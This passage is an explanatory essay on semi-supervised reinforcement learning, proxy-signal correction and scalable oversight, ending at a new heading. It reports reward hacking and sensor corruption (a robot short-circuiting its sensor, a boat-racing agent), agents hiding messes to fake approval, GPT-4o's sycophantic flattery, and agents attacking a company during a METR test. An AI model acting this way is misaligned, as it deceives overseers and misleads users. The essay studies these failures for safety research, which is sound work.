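Unlabelled episodes can also improve the *Bellman updates* that many reinforcement learning algorithms use. These updates, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, work out how good a situation is from how good the next one is. Let V(s) be the total reward that the agent expects from situation s onwards. If the agent moves from s to s′ and earns reward r on the way, then on average

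V(s) = r + γV(s′),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate of V(s) towards the right-hand side. Suppose a delivery robot has learned from labelled episodes that reaching the loading bay is worth 10. In an unlabelled episode, it finds that a staircase leads to the bay. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the move itself, the staircase is worth 9, and the corridor that leads to the staircase is worth 8.1. The robot has learned a useful route from an episode whose reward it never saw. However, the update contains r, which is exactly what an unlabelled episode hides. The algorithm must either estimate r or already know that moves like this one earn nothing.

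The last candidate is a learned model of the environment, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. Unlabelled episodes are as useful as labelled ones for learning this model, because both show what followed each action. The agent can then use the model to plan ahead or to practise in simulation. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. They pointed out that such an agent can learn how its environment works without incurring the penalty. In some cases the best agent does this before it observes any rewards, so that it knows which rewards are worth the penalty.

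Reward estimators have a risk that the other methods don't. A policy trained on an estimator's predictions can exploit its errors, much as it would exploit a judgment based on a ten-second glance. Fresh labels can correct this, but only if they cover the new behavior. A model of the environment can also be wrong, but its errors are about facts the agent observes in every episode. Such a model still doesn't show which outcomes are good, so even a million practice bookings won't reveal whether the client hates seafood.

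An estimator also has to work in situations where the agent has never seen a reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) criticises existing reward models for this setting because they need to observe the reward for every combination of situation and action. That is possible in a small maze but not for party plans, since no two plans are the same.

### Choosing which episodes to ask about

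*Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) describes an everyday example of active learning that Christiano gave in October 2016. A phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. It has never done anything similar and can't tell whether the alert was a good idea, so it sends a record of its decision to an evaluator at the company that makes the software. The evaluator studies the record, asks the owner how the interruption felt, and decides whether alerts during calls are desirable. The phone learns from the answer when to interrupt in future.

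Christiano said that a good evaluation of a decision the machine made in one second might take several hours. He proposed spending those hours on the decisions where feedback would reduce uncertainty the most.

Krueger and colleagues showed why this rule needs a qualification. Ordinary active learning aims to learn the labels, so it makes sense to ask wherever the learner is most uncertain. But an agent needs to know a reward only if the answer could change what it does. Every game of chess begins from the same board, for example, so there is no point in asking how good that position is. The researchers built a small test environment shaped like a Y lying on its side, where the agent must walk along a stem before reaching a fork. It collects the rewards on the stem whatever it does, so even if it is completely uncertain about them, only the two states at the far end are worth asking about.

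They measured the worth of a question by its *value of information*, which compares two versions of the agent. One knows the reward for taking action a in situation s, and the other doesn't. The value of information is the difference between the rewards that the two can expect to earn in an episode. The agent should then ask about that reward roughly

k × E × VOI / c

times, where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the value of information, c is the cost of a question, and k is a constant that sets how eager the agent is to ask. Suppose that knowing whether people like alerts during calls would improve the phone's performance by 0.05 per episode, that there are 2,000 episodes left, and that a question costs 10. With k = 1, the phone should ask ten times. With only 200 episodes left, it should ask once.

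This formula is an approximation, and the exact answer is very hard to calculate even in the simplest version of the problem. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses one of K levers, each of which pays out at random around its own fixed average. Krueger and colleagues measured how far an agent falls short of an ideal one that always pulls the best lever and never pays to look. Over n rounds the shortfall is

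E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ],

where μ* is the average of the best lever, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 if it didn't. Rewards that the agent never saw count in full, as in Christiano's setting. If each lever either pays or doesn't, an exact solution has to consider on the order of n²ᴷ possible states of knowledge. With six levers and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10⁴⁸.

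The usual shortcuts fail as well. An agent that evaluates one question at a time stops asking too soon, because a single answer rarely changes which lever it thinks is best, so each question seems worthless. Common exploration rules, such as favouring levers that might turn out to be good, don't determine when to ask, because asking always costs more than pulling the same lever without seeing the reward. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many answers in a row it would take to change the agent's choice of best lever. The agent keeps asking only while that many questions would cost less than the loss it expects from settling on its current favourite, multiplied by an adjustable constant. For example, if it would take 30 questions at a cost of 2 each, the total cost is 60, so with a constant of 1 the agent should keep asking if it expects to lose 100 by settling now.

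A penalty for each look at the reward also makes learning slower in the worst case. The shortfall grows in proportion to n^(2/3) over n rounds, compared with n^(1/2) for an ordinary bandit. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 10,000 instead of 1,000. This happens because telling two nearly equal levers apart takes many looks, and each look incurs the full penalty even though choosing the wrong lever would lose almost no reward.

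Another of their results is that the best strategy in a bandit is to ask for a while and then stop for good. This conflicts with Christiano's advice in counterfactual oversight to keep the chance of consulting a person above zero, however good the predictions become. If a question isn't worth asking now, it will be worth even less later, because the agent will know the same things and have fewer rounds left in which to use the answer. The argument is correct, but it assumes that the levers never change, whereas people's wishes do. A phone that stopped asking in its first month would miss the change in its owner's wishes when they became an emergency doctor.

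Krueger and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees a reward immediately and can ask only about what it is currently doing. They acknowledged that this requires keeping a person on call, which is costly in itself, and that it can't work when the agent acts much faster than the person. In Christiano's example, the phone sends its record after the event, so the evaluator can spend hours on it.

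### The safety problems that missing rewards expose

Learning from fewer labels would be useful to anyone who trains agents, but Christiano included semi-supervised reinforcement learning in *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he wanted to fund, which asked for work that helps alignment more than it helps AI in general. One argument for including it is that labels are harder to get for some goals than for others. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wrote that people could already write down an objective for an agent that runs a company for profit. Profit is easy to measure, so that agent gains little from learning with fewer labels, while an agent that has to satisfy careful human judgement gains a lot. Better methods would therefore narrow the gap between the two agents, though they would also speed up some work unrelated to safety.

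Christiano also thought that semi-supervised reinforcement learning exposes problems that matter for safety and that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to hide. One is noticing when the context has changed. Suppose the phone's owner changes jobs and now needs every alert at once. If the phone saw its reward after every alert, the reward would drop and the phone would adjust. If it sees its reward on one episode in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand episodes will pass without a label. Meanwhile, its estimator will keep making confident predictions based on the old job. To do well, the phone has to recognise from its ordinary observations that things have changed and its predictions may no longer hold, and in the active version it should then ask for a label.

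The agent must also act while it is uncertain about its reward. Ordinary agents often deal with uncertainty by trying the uncertain action and seeing what reward follows, which fails when the reward stays hidden. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an example where going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, and the agent can never observe which. If the gold is worth 5, the chest 30 and a snake −10, and the agent thinks the chest and the snake are equally likely, it expects going left to be worth 10 on average. An agent that maximizes expected reward will therefore go left every time and never learn whether it is reaching the chest or a snake. The paper's method is pessimistic where the reward can't be known, so it takes the gold.

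Christiano's setting is less extreme, because any episode might get a label and the uncertainty is usually temporary. But pessimism has a drawback there too, because an agent that avoids everything it is unsure about will produce few surprising episodes, and its labels will mostly confirm what it already knows. Which attitude is better depends on how much harm the agent can do before it gets an answer. An unwanted alert during a call does little harm, so the phone can reasonably experiment.

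The remaining problem is asking the overseer useful questions. A request for feedback is a simple question, but choosing it well requires some understanding of what the overseer knows and what the agent would do with each possible answer. The overseer's answer may also be misleading. Christiano noted in the interview with Davey that an owner who was annoyed by an alert may still have needed it. The agent may also find questions that take less effort to answer and give nearly the same information as a full evaluation, but it then needs to know when to trust those answers.

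An agent that chooses its own questions also has some control over what the overseer learns about it. If it asks only about episodes that confuse it, the overseer will never see the ones where it is confident and wrong. Having the overseer label a few randomly chosen episodes as well would guard against this.

### Experiments with rewards that are only pretending to be expensive

Researchers could test all this without lengthy human evaluations by taking a task whose reward a program already computes and hiding that reward from the agent most of the time. The program still records the reward for every episode, so the researchers can measure exactly how well the agent did on the unlabelled ones. They couldn't do this if a person needed three hours to work out each reward.

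Christiano's proposed experiments began with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They would test whether an agent that sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as fast as one that sees it on every episode. He thought success was quite likely because the reward is so simple. The agent typically earns a point for each moment the pole stays up, and an estimator can learn that from very few examples. Success would show that the algorithm works, but it would be little evidence that the algorithm could handle a task like party planning.

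The next experiments would use Atari video games, where the agent could request the reward at a few well-chosen moments, such as when an enemy ship explodes, and work out the scoring from those. Later experiments would use tasks with more complicated rewards, preferably in the real world, such as teaching a robot to walk. If the agent learned from few enough labels, a person could supply them directly.

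These experiments would show after the fact how many labels an agent needed on each task. In his list of topics, Christiano asks "how few reward labels can we get away with" and how researchers could reason about that number in advance. The second question is harder because the number depends on how simple the reward is, and nobody knows how to describe the reward for the tasks that most need careful human evaluation.

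## Can cheap signals stand in for a rare, careful evaluation?

An agent that can't see its reward can often see something related to it. For example, a user who glances at a party plan for ten seconds may press a button, complain or say thanks. In February 2016, about three months before his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Christiano published an essay about using such side information. He wanted a system to learn from an easily obtained signal in every case and a careful label in a few, without inheriting the easily obtained signal's mistakes.

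### Correcting the cheap signal

Let x be the information available to the system when it makes a decision, including the decision itself. Let z be the cheap signal that arrives afterwards, and y the careful label. The system receives x and z in every case, but y in only a random fraction ε of cases. It has to learn a function h(x) that predicts y. This function can't use z, because the system needs the prediction to choose between possible decisions before anyone has reacted to them.

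The system first uses the labelled cases to fit another predictor, g(x, z), which does use the cheap signal. For party plans, g might predict a rating of 0.9 when the user liked the plan at a glance and the budget adds up, and 0.4 when the user liked it but the budget looks too small. Then the system trains h on all the cases. In an unlabelled case, the target for h is simply g(x, z). In a labelled case, the target is

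g(x, z) + (y − g(x, z)) / ε.

If 1% of cases have labels, the correction is 100 times the error in g, which makes up for the 99 cases in 100 where nobody checked. Averaged over the random draw, the target is

(1 − ε) · g + ε · [g + (y − g)/ε] = y.

The target is therefore unbiased however bad g is. Its variance, which measures how much it jumps around from one draw to the next, is

(y − g)² (1 − ε)/ε.

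If h is trained to minimize the squared difference from its target, the expected squared difference is (h − y)² plus this variance. The variance doesn't depend on h, so the best h is the same as if every case had a careful label. Errors in g make the targets noisier without biasing them, so h needs more cases to learn the same thing.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the true label is 1. If g predicts 0, the target is 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01, so its variance is 99. If g predicts 0.9, the target is 0.9 or 10.9 with the same probabilities, and its variance is 0.99. Reducing the predictor's error tenfold therefore reduces the variance a hundredfold.

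Some of that gain doesn't need a cheap signal. If every plan deserves a 1, always guessing 0.9 does just as well. In a fairer test, half the plans deserve a 1 and half deserve a 0. The best constant guess is then 0.5, which gives a variance of 24.75. If the user's glance lets g predict 0.9 for the good plans and 0.1 for the bad ones, the variance is 0.99 again.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives the formula for the precision of an average computed from targets like these, including the effect of the labels' natural spread. With 10,000 plans, 100 careful labels and no cheap signal, the average rating has a typical error of 0.05. Adding the glances reduces it to about 0.011. Matching that without glances would take about 2,000 careful labels, which adds 5,700 hours of checking at three hours a plan. Glancing at all 10,000 plans takes 28 hours.

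Statisticians had used this kind of correction long before 2016. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the division by the sampling probability to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), and the version that adds predictions to Cassel and colleagues (1976). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed a later relative, described in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, as in the study of protein structures. The method averages the predictions over all the unmeasured cases and subtracts their average error on the measured ones. They wanted trustworthy confidence intervals for a quantity such as an average, whereas Christiano wanted targets for training a system.

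### Conditions for the correction

The calculation assumes that g was not fitted to the label used to check it. If g memorizes the labelled cases, its error on them is zero and the correction disappears, but its errors on the unlabelled cases remain. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by requiring a predictor fitted to separate data. Zrnic and Candès also describe a sequential version that takes the cases one at a time and improves the predictor as labels arrive. This suits an agent that keeps working while it learns, since it can record each prediction before anyone draws the random number.

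The probability of labelling a case can vary, as long as it is known. Zrnic and Candès divide each correction by that case's own probability, and label more often where they expect the predictor to be wrong. Suppose the predictor g is off by 0.1 on half the plans and by 0.5 on the other half, and people can label 1% overall. Uniform random labelling gives an average variance of about 12.9. Labelling 0.33% of the easy plans and 1.67% of the hard ones reduces it to about 8.9. Counterfactual oversight needs the same division by probability if reviewers concentrate on the most informative decisions.

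It also makes confident mistakes harder to correct. If g is confidently wrong about a bad plan, the error is never corrected when the plan had no chance of being labeled. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 and the plan does get a label, the correction is 1,000 times the size of the error.

A cheap signal can also make things worse. If g is off by 0.8 on every plan, the variance is about 63, compared with 24.75 for guessing 0.5 every time. *PPI++* (2023) notes that prediction-powered inference can likewise give wider intervals than the labelled data alone when the predictions are poor, and offers a version that adapts to their quality. The problem matters more for an agent than for a scientist, because proteins don't change in response to the predictor, while an agent in training moves towards whatever decisions g overrates, a problem called reward-model over-optimization. Fresh random labels keep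 the targets unbiased as this happens, but the targets become noisiest when g's errors are largest.

Researchers now face this problem when they train language models, the systems that write text in chat programs, because the substitute for careful evaluation often comes from another AI system. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists recent examples, including DeepSeek-V4, which grades responses against a rubric during its own training, and Kimi K3, whose developers used an AI judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament. The paper also notes that errors in how such rewards express confidence pass into the trained policy.

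Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied a related correction to this kind of training. An AI judge had compared many pairs of answers, and people had compared a smaller number. The method computes the training loss from the judge's choices, then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, measured on the pairs that people compared. In experiments on tasks including summarization and short dialogues, it performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone.

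They warn that simply mixing the two kinds of label does not generally remove the bias. If a judge overrates long answers and people label 1% of the pairs, a plain mixture keeps 99% of the judge's preference for length. They also had to reweight the human-labelled pairs, because those answers could come from a different system than the one in training. Christiano's random draw avoids reweighting because the labelled cases come from the system's own decisions.

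### What an agent gains by faking the signal

The May 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning also claims that an agent gains nothing by pressing the button itself if its reward is a rare but accurate evaluation. It would gain if button presses were its reward. Here the button only helps the agent learn whether the user liked the plan, and the agent loses that information if it presses the button itself.

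Amodei, Olah and colleagues made the same argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about a cleaning robot that could hide a mess under the rug. The robot would avoid hiding the mess because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the real reward. They added that such a robot may have a reason to be open with people, because it benefits from as much easily collected feedback as possible about how the careful evaluation will turn out.

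Suppose the robot doesn't know which of two detergents works better, and someone carefully inspects its work after one cleaning in 100. The user's reaction after every cleaning is evidence about the detergents, unless the robot covers the bad patches with the rug. Then the user looks pleased whichever detergent was used, and the robot can learn about the detergents only from the inspections, about once every 100 cleanings.

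The February algorithm shows how this incentive would arise in training. When the robot hides a mess, the user is pleased, so g predicts 1, but the careful label is 0. With ε = 0.01, the target is 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99 in the remaining case. The average is 0, so in the long run the robot gets no reward for hiding a mess.

Hiding messes looks excellent in the short run. The robot has a 37% chance of hiding 100 messes without an inspection, and training strengthens the habit each time. After a few bad inspections, g can learn that a pleased user and a bulging rug together predict a rating near 0, and the unlabelled cases then discourage hiding too. But this only works if the records show the rug. If g's only input is the user's face, it can only learn that a pleased user is weaker evidence of a high rating than before.

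The claim assumes that the careful evaluation can't be fooled. If the inspector doesn't look under the rug either, the careful label is 1, g correctly predicted 1, and the correction is zero. A rare evaluation can be more thorough than a frequent one, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to fool.

It also assumes that training produces an agent that pursues the careful evaluation and treats everything else as evidence about it. Training adjusts the policy towards higher targets, and pleasing the user gets the same targets as pleasing the inspector wherever the two agree. If they rarely disagree, a random sample can miss the disagreements, just as it can miss rare failures. The agent may then have learned to please the user without its labels showing this.

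Losing information deters an agent only if it cares about later episodes. Christiano's objective adds up the reward over all episodes, so a robot that spoils its evidence in one does worse in later ones. Many reinforcement learning methods instead train each action to maximize reward only within its own episode. A robot trained that way neither gains nor loses by faking the user's reaction at the end of a cleaning, so a habit of faking could persist.

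An agent that wants information about its evaluation can still do harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), found that OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's scorer. Those agents were not semi-supervised learners, so the incident does not test Christiano's claim.

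### Rewards that the agent can't trust

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied mathematically whether an agent is protected if it treats an observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In another, taken from a real experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets, scoring highly while losing every race.

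In their model, each situation s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where Cₛ is whatever the sensor does to the reward in that situation. In most places Cₛ leaves the reward alone, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1. Regret here compares the agent's true reward with that of an agent that knows everything about its environment.

Without some assumption about Cₛ, no agent can do well in every case. Any environment has a mirror image in which the true reward everywhere is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the sensor reverses it back. The agent observes the same numbers in both, so it behaves identically. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the shower is wonderful and baking cakes is worthless, or the reverse. Over t steps, the agent's true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. Everitt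 and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

That result is unsurprising because it lets the sensor do anything. The next result is closer to Christiano's claim. Everitt and colleagues assumed that at most a few situations are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They compared an agent that maximizes the observed reward with one that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. Both can have nearly the worst possible regret. With 100 situations where corruption might occur, the loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

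The first agent goes to the shower. The second uses the reading only as evidence of the true reward, but it still has to decide which reading best indicates a high true reward, and then it goes where it finds that reading. If the sensor is corrupt there, the agent stays, because nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the sensor. This is a worst case in a specially constructed set of environments, so it doesn't mean that such agents usually fail. But it does show that treating the reading as evidence is not enough when the evidence about each situation comes only from that situation.

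Everitt and colleagues' remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a situation while it is somewhere else. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and the agent knows that its sensor is corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary agent reads a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. Both readings may be right, or the true reward may be 0 in both rooms with B corrupt, or 1 in both with A corrupt. Now suppose the agent gets a report on both rooms while standing in A and another while standing in B, and both reports give 0 for A and 1 for B. The reports could be wrong only if the sensor were corrupt in both rooms, so the agent can conclude that B is better.

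The agent can learn the true rewards if it can get reports on every situation either from a place where the sensor is certain to be correct or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt places. If at most three places are corrupt, reports from seven are enough, because at least four of them must be correct. The average regret of the agent that uses rewards as evidence then shrinks to zero over time.

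The proof guarantees this in finite time, but the upper bound is large. For an environment with ten situations and four actions, where getting from any situation to any other takes at most five steps on average, the bound is about 21 billion steps. That bound is for an agent that acts at random, so a sensible agent should need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues argued that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet the condition, because the agent could receive a supervisor's careful evaluation of any situation once it is back in the lab. The showering robot could also ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is good. They thought stories would work too, since people can tell a story about any situation almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of nearby situations. They concluded that evaluations and stories could solve the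 problem of faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that ordinary reinforcement learning probably couldn't.

A rare, careful evaluation helps only if it reaches the agent by a route that the agent's present situation can't corrupt. If the robot gets such an evaluation in one episode in 100, but receives it through the short-circuited sensor while in the shower, it reads 1 like all the others. Christiano's phone, which sends a record of its decision to an evaluator elsewhere, comes close to meeting this condition, provided that the answer returns through an uncorrupted channel. Showing an agent its reward at the end of some episodes does not meet it. The theorem also covers only corruption that depends on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues set aside evaluators who misjudge a situation in the same way wherever the agent hears about it, because they say this problem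 needs different assumptions.

One proposed fallback for agents that can't get trustworthy reports is *quantilization*, in which the agent chooses at random among all the situations with a high observed reward instead of seeking the highest. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. Quantilization needs no careful evaluations, but it gives up some reward and doesn't protect the agent when corrupt situations outnumber good ones.

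### When users' ratings became a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals are used to rate each of the model's responses during training. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

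Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect and useful, and OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI used the ratings as part of the reward, so a reply that pleased the user was rewarded whether or not it was good. In Christiano's method, the ratings would only help predict a careful judgement, and reviewers would correct the predictions on a random sample of conversations. Whether that would have caught the flattery in OpenAI's model depends on the reviewers. Someone who reads a single friendly reply may like it as much as the user did, and the harms OpenAI worried about, such as emotional over-reliance, may take many conversations to appear.

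OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of signal. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the program. The results were good, as one would expect of a model trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

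OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company did, but weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI published it a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI didn't report how much the thumbs ratings contributed on their own. The training OpenAI described was ordinary reinforcement learning with several rewards, so the case illustrates the failure Christiano wanted to avoid but doesn't test his alternative.

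In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, though a slower one that is probably harder to win with flattery. In the later account, OpenAI also promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when user metrics look good. A few careful judgements could then keep a bad model from being released, whereas in Christiano's method they would have changed what the model learned.

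## How did the idea enter the 2016 list of concrete safety problems?

Less than seven weeks after Christiano published his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the idea appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Amodei and four other researchers from Google Brain, Stanford and OpenAI. They wanted to list safety problems that researchers could already test on existing systems. They thought discussing accidents in terms of superintelligent machines led to needless speculation.

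### The right objective at too high a price

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as a case in which designers had an objective in mind but the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. Designers may write down the wrong objective. They may know the right objective, or have a way to evaluate it such as asking a person, but evaluating it may take too many resources to do often. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from poor data.

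"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. With the wrong objective, the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or covers a mess so that it can't see the mess. While learning, it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket. Lost property illustrates the problem of an objective that is hard to evaluate often. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray cellphone, and it can't keep asking everyone in the office whether they have lost something.

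"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this problem scalable oversight, though its abstract uses "scalable supervision". The second name appears once more in the overview, which groups the problem "to a lesser extent" with wrong objectives. That grouping makes sense, because a robot whose designers lack the resources for the right evaluation will train on a less demanding one, which is itself a slightly wrong objective.

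In a conversation published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei explained the example. A robot that asks about every object always does the right thing, but nobody would buy it. A robot that asks a couple of times and then watches where people leave things would be useful, but it might throw away something its owner wanted. A concert ticket, for example, is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow. Amodei called the robot a parable about how subtle human preferences can be, and he was optimistic about solving the problem in the robot's case.

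In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) explained that a system must use feedback efficiently because asking too often would be annoying. The parable makes this problem look easier than it is, because a question about a phone takes five seconds. In Section 5 of the paper, on scalable oversight, the objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail, which is much closer to Christiano's three-hour evaluations.

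### What the authors took from the essay

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges in a footnote that its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of its coauthors. The paper and the essay share a definition, the random and active versions, the main candidate algorithms, and the argument that an agent gains nothing by hiding a mess from the user. The paper omits the essay's formula, which counted each request for feedback as a thousand episodes, and includes only the advice that the agent should economize on both requests and training time.

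"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the active version, in which the agent chooses when to ask for feedback, as the most interesting. The lost phone example shows why. Suppose the robot picks up 200 objects a day, its owner wants one in 500 of them back, and the robot asks about a random 1%. It will ask about a valued object only once every 250 days on average, and by then it will have handled about 100 valued objects. A robot that asks about the objects it can't classify should do much better, provided it recognizes that a phone is an unclear case.

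Section 5 emphasizes finding proxies and learning when they are valid. The robot might learn from a few detailed inspections that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspector's verdict. It might then learn that visible dirt predicts the answer. Ten three-hour inspections and 1,000 ten-second questions would take people about 33 hours, and the robot could check for dirt a million times by itself. But if the answer matches the inspection 95% of the time and the dirt check matches the answer 95% of the time, the dirt check may match the inspection only 90% of the time, because the errors can add up. Agreement will probably fall further once the robot trains on the dirt check.

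The authors were hopeful about reward estimators because many reinforcement learning programs already contain something similar. A common kind of program keeps a *baseline*, a prediction of how much reward to expect, and changes its policy in proportion to

R − b,

where R is the reward it received and b is the baseline. Learning b is much like learning to predict rewards, so the machinery exists. However, mistakes in the two predictions have different effects. If b depends only on the situation and not on the action, an error in it makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction. An estimate that replaces R in an unlabelled episode can push the policy the wrong way every time.

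### The proposed experiments

The experiments also follow the essay, starting with control tasks in which the agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes, then moving to Atari games, and finally to harder tasks for which a person supplies the rewards.

One of the control tasks is swinging up a pendulum, and the version in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, shows how simple the reward is. According to *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, a page of notes on a personal website, the reward at each step is

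−(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²),

where θ is the pendulum's angle from upright, ω is its speed and u is the force that the agent applies. The agent can observe or work out all three. An estimator that knew the form of the equation could find its three coefficients from three labelled steps, and one labelled episode contains many more than that.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described an Atari test in which the agent sees a few direct rewards and otherwise relies on the score shown on the screen. Researchers could then make the score less trustworthy by letting the agent change the displayed number without changing the real one, or by making it pause the game to see the score. They could also make it learn from rougher signals, such as sounds that usually accompany points. Changing the display would be a form of cheating, and researchers could count how often the agent did it.

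In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that some of the paper's problems were already appearing in Gym. The notes on the pendulum task list an environment named SemiSupervisedPendulumRandom-v0, which, judging by its name, is the random version of the first experiment.

### Bulk hints and layers of agents

Section 5 contains two further approaches to scalable oversight. In *distant supervision*, people give the system facts about its decisions in bulk, or rough hints about the right evaluations, instead of evaluating a few decisions one by one. For example, someone can tell a program that is learning grammar that sentences contain at least one noun on average. If the program finds a noun in only half of a million unlabelled sentences, it must be missing some. When the person can supply an exact average m, a simple version of the method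 minimizes

L + λ(m − m̂)²,

where L is the error on the labelled examples, m̂ is the average of the program's guesses on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how much the hint counts. Users of another system, DeepDive, write rules that each produce many unreliable labels. A rule for party plans might mark down every plan whose venue is too small for the guest list.

These hints take little time to give, but an average doesn't show which plans are bad. Many of the methods also assume that cases come independently from the same source, but an agent's plans change as it learns. If the hint is that 20% of plans go over budget and the agent stops making that mistake, an estimator that still follows the hint will keep marking down a fifth of its plans. Amodei and colleagues recognised that applying distant supervision to agents would need new work, and they saw it as a complement to semi-supervised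 reinforcement learning.

In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level agent makes a few broad choices and delegates each to a sub-agent, which may delegate parts of it further. Suppose a night's cleaning takes 50,000 motor commands but only 20 top-level choices, such as "clean the kitchen". If the office manager rates the whole night once, the top-level agent has to work out which of 20 choices earned the rating, rather than which of 50,000 commands. The top-level agent gives the kitchen sub-agent an artificial reward for a clean kitchen, and the kitchen sub-agent rewards the one that wipes the counter. The lower levels get plenty of feedback without using any of the manager's time.

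Amodei and colleagues thought this approach especially promising in combination with neural networks. They also noted that a sub-agent may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve a person's. For example, a sub-agent rewarded for an empty desk may sweep a phone into the bin. To correct this, the manager's rating has to reflect the missing phone, and the top-level agent has to trace the bad rating back to the reward it gave for empty desks. The top-level agent can reward a sub-agent frequently, but these artificial rewards are proxies too.

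### What Section 5 left out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not discuss counterfactual oversight in Section 5, although Christiano co-wrote the paper. The closest idea in the section is the random version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, but the section doesn't discuss sampling after deployment or warn that an agent might learn to recognise the episodes people will label.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also leaves out *bootstrapping*, a way to obtain good evaluations of systems that are more capable than a person. In his 2017 slides, Christiano described an expert who first trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, taking more time, to find better decisions, and the process repeats. He listed semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve for this plan. The plan needs it because evaluations that require a person, a machine and extra time will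 be slow, so there will be few of them.

Learning from few labels was one component of Christiano's wider plan. Section 5 presents it on its own and assumes a "reliable but sparse" measure of approval. The section covers how to train over many episodes with few good evaluations, but not how to get a good evaluation of work that is hard to judge.

The authors gave no reason for these omissions. The most likely reason is that they wanted problems ready for experiments, and it is easier to hide the reward in a video game than to test a guarantee about deployed systems. Amodei told his interviewer, Baum, that he cared most about being able to test an idea, see which part of the problem a system has, and try again. He also thought the paper was well received by machine learning researchers, including Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term AI risk, because it posed problems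 people could write papers about.

### Asking only when the data leave room for doubt

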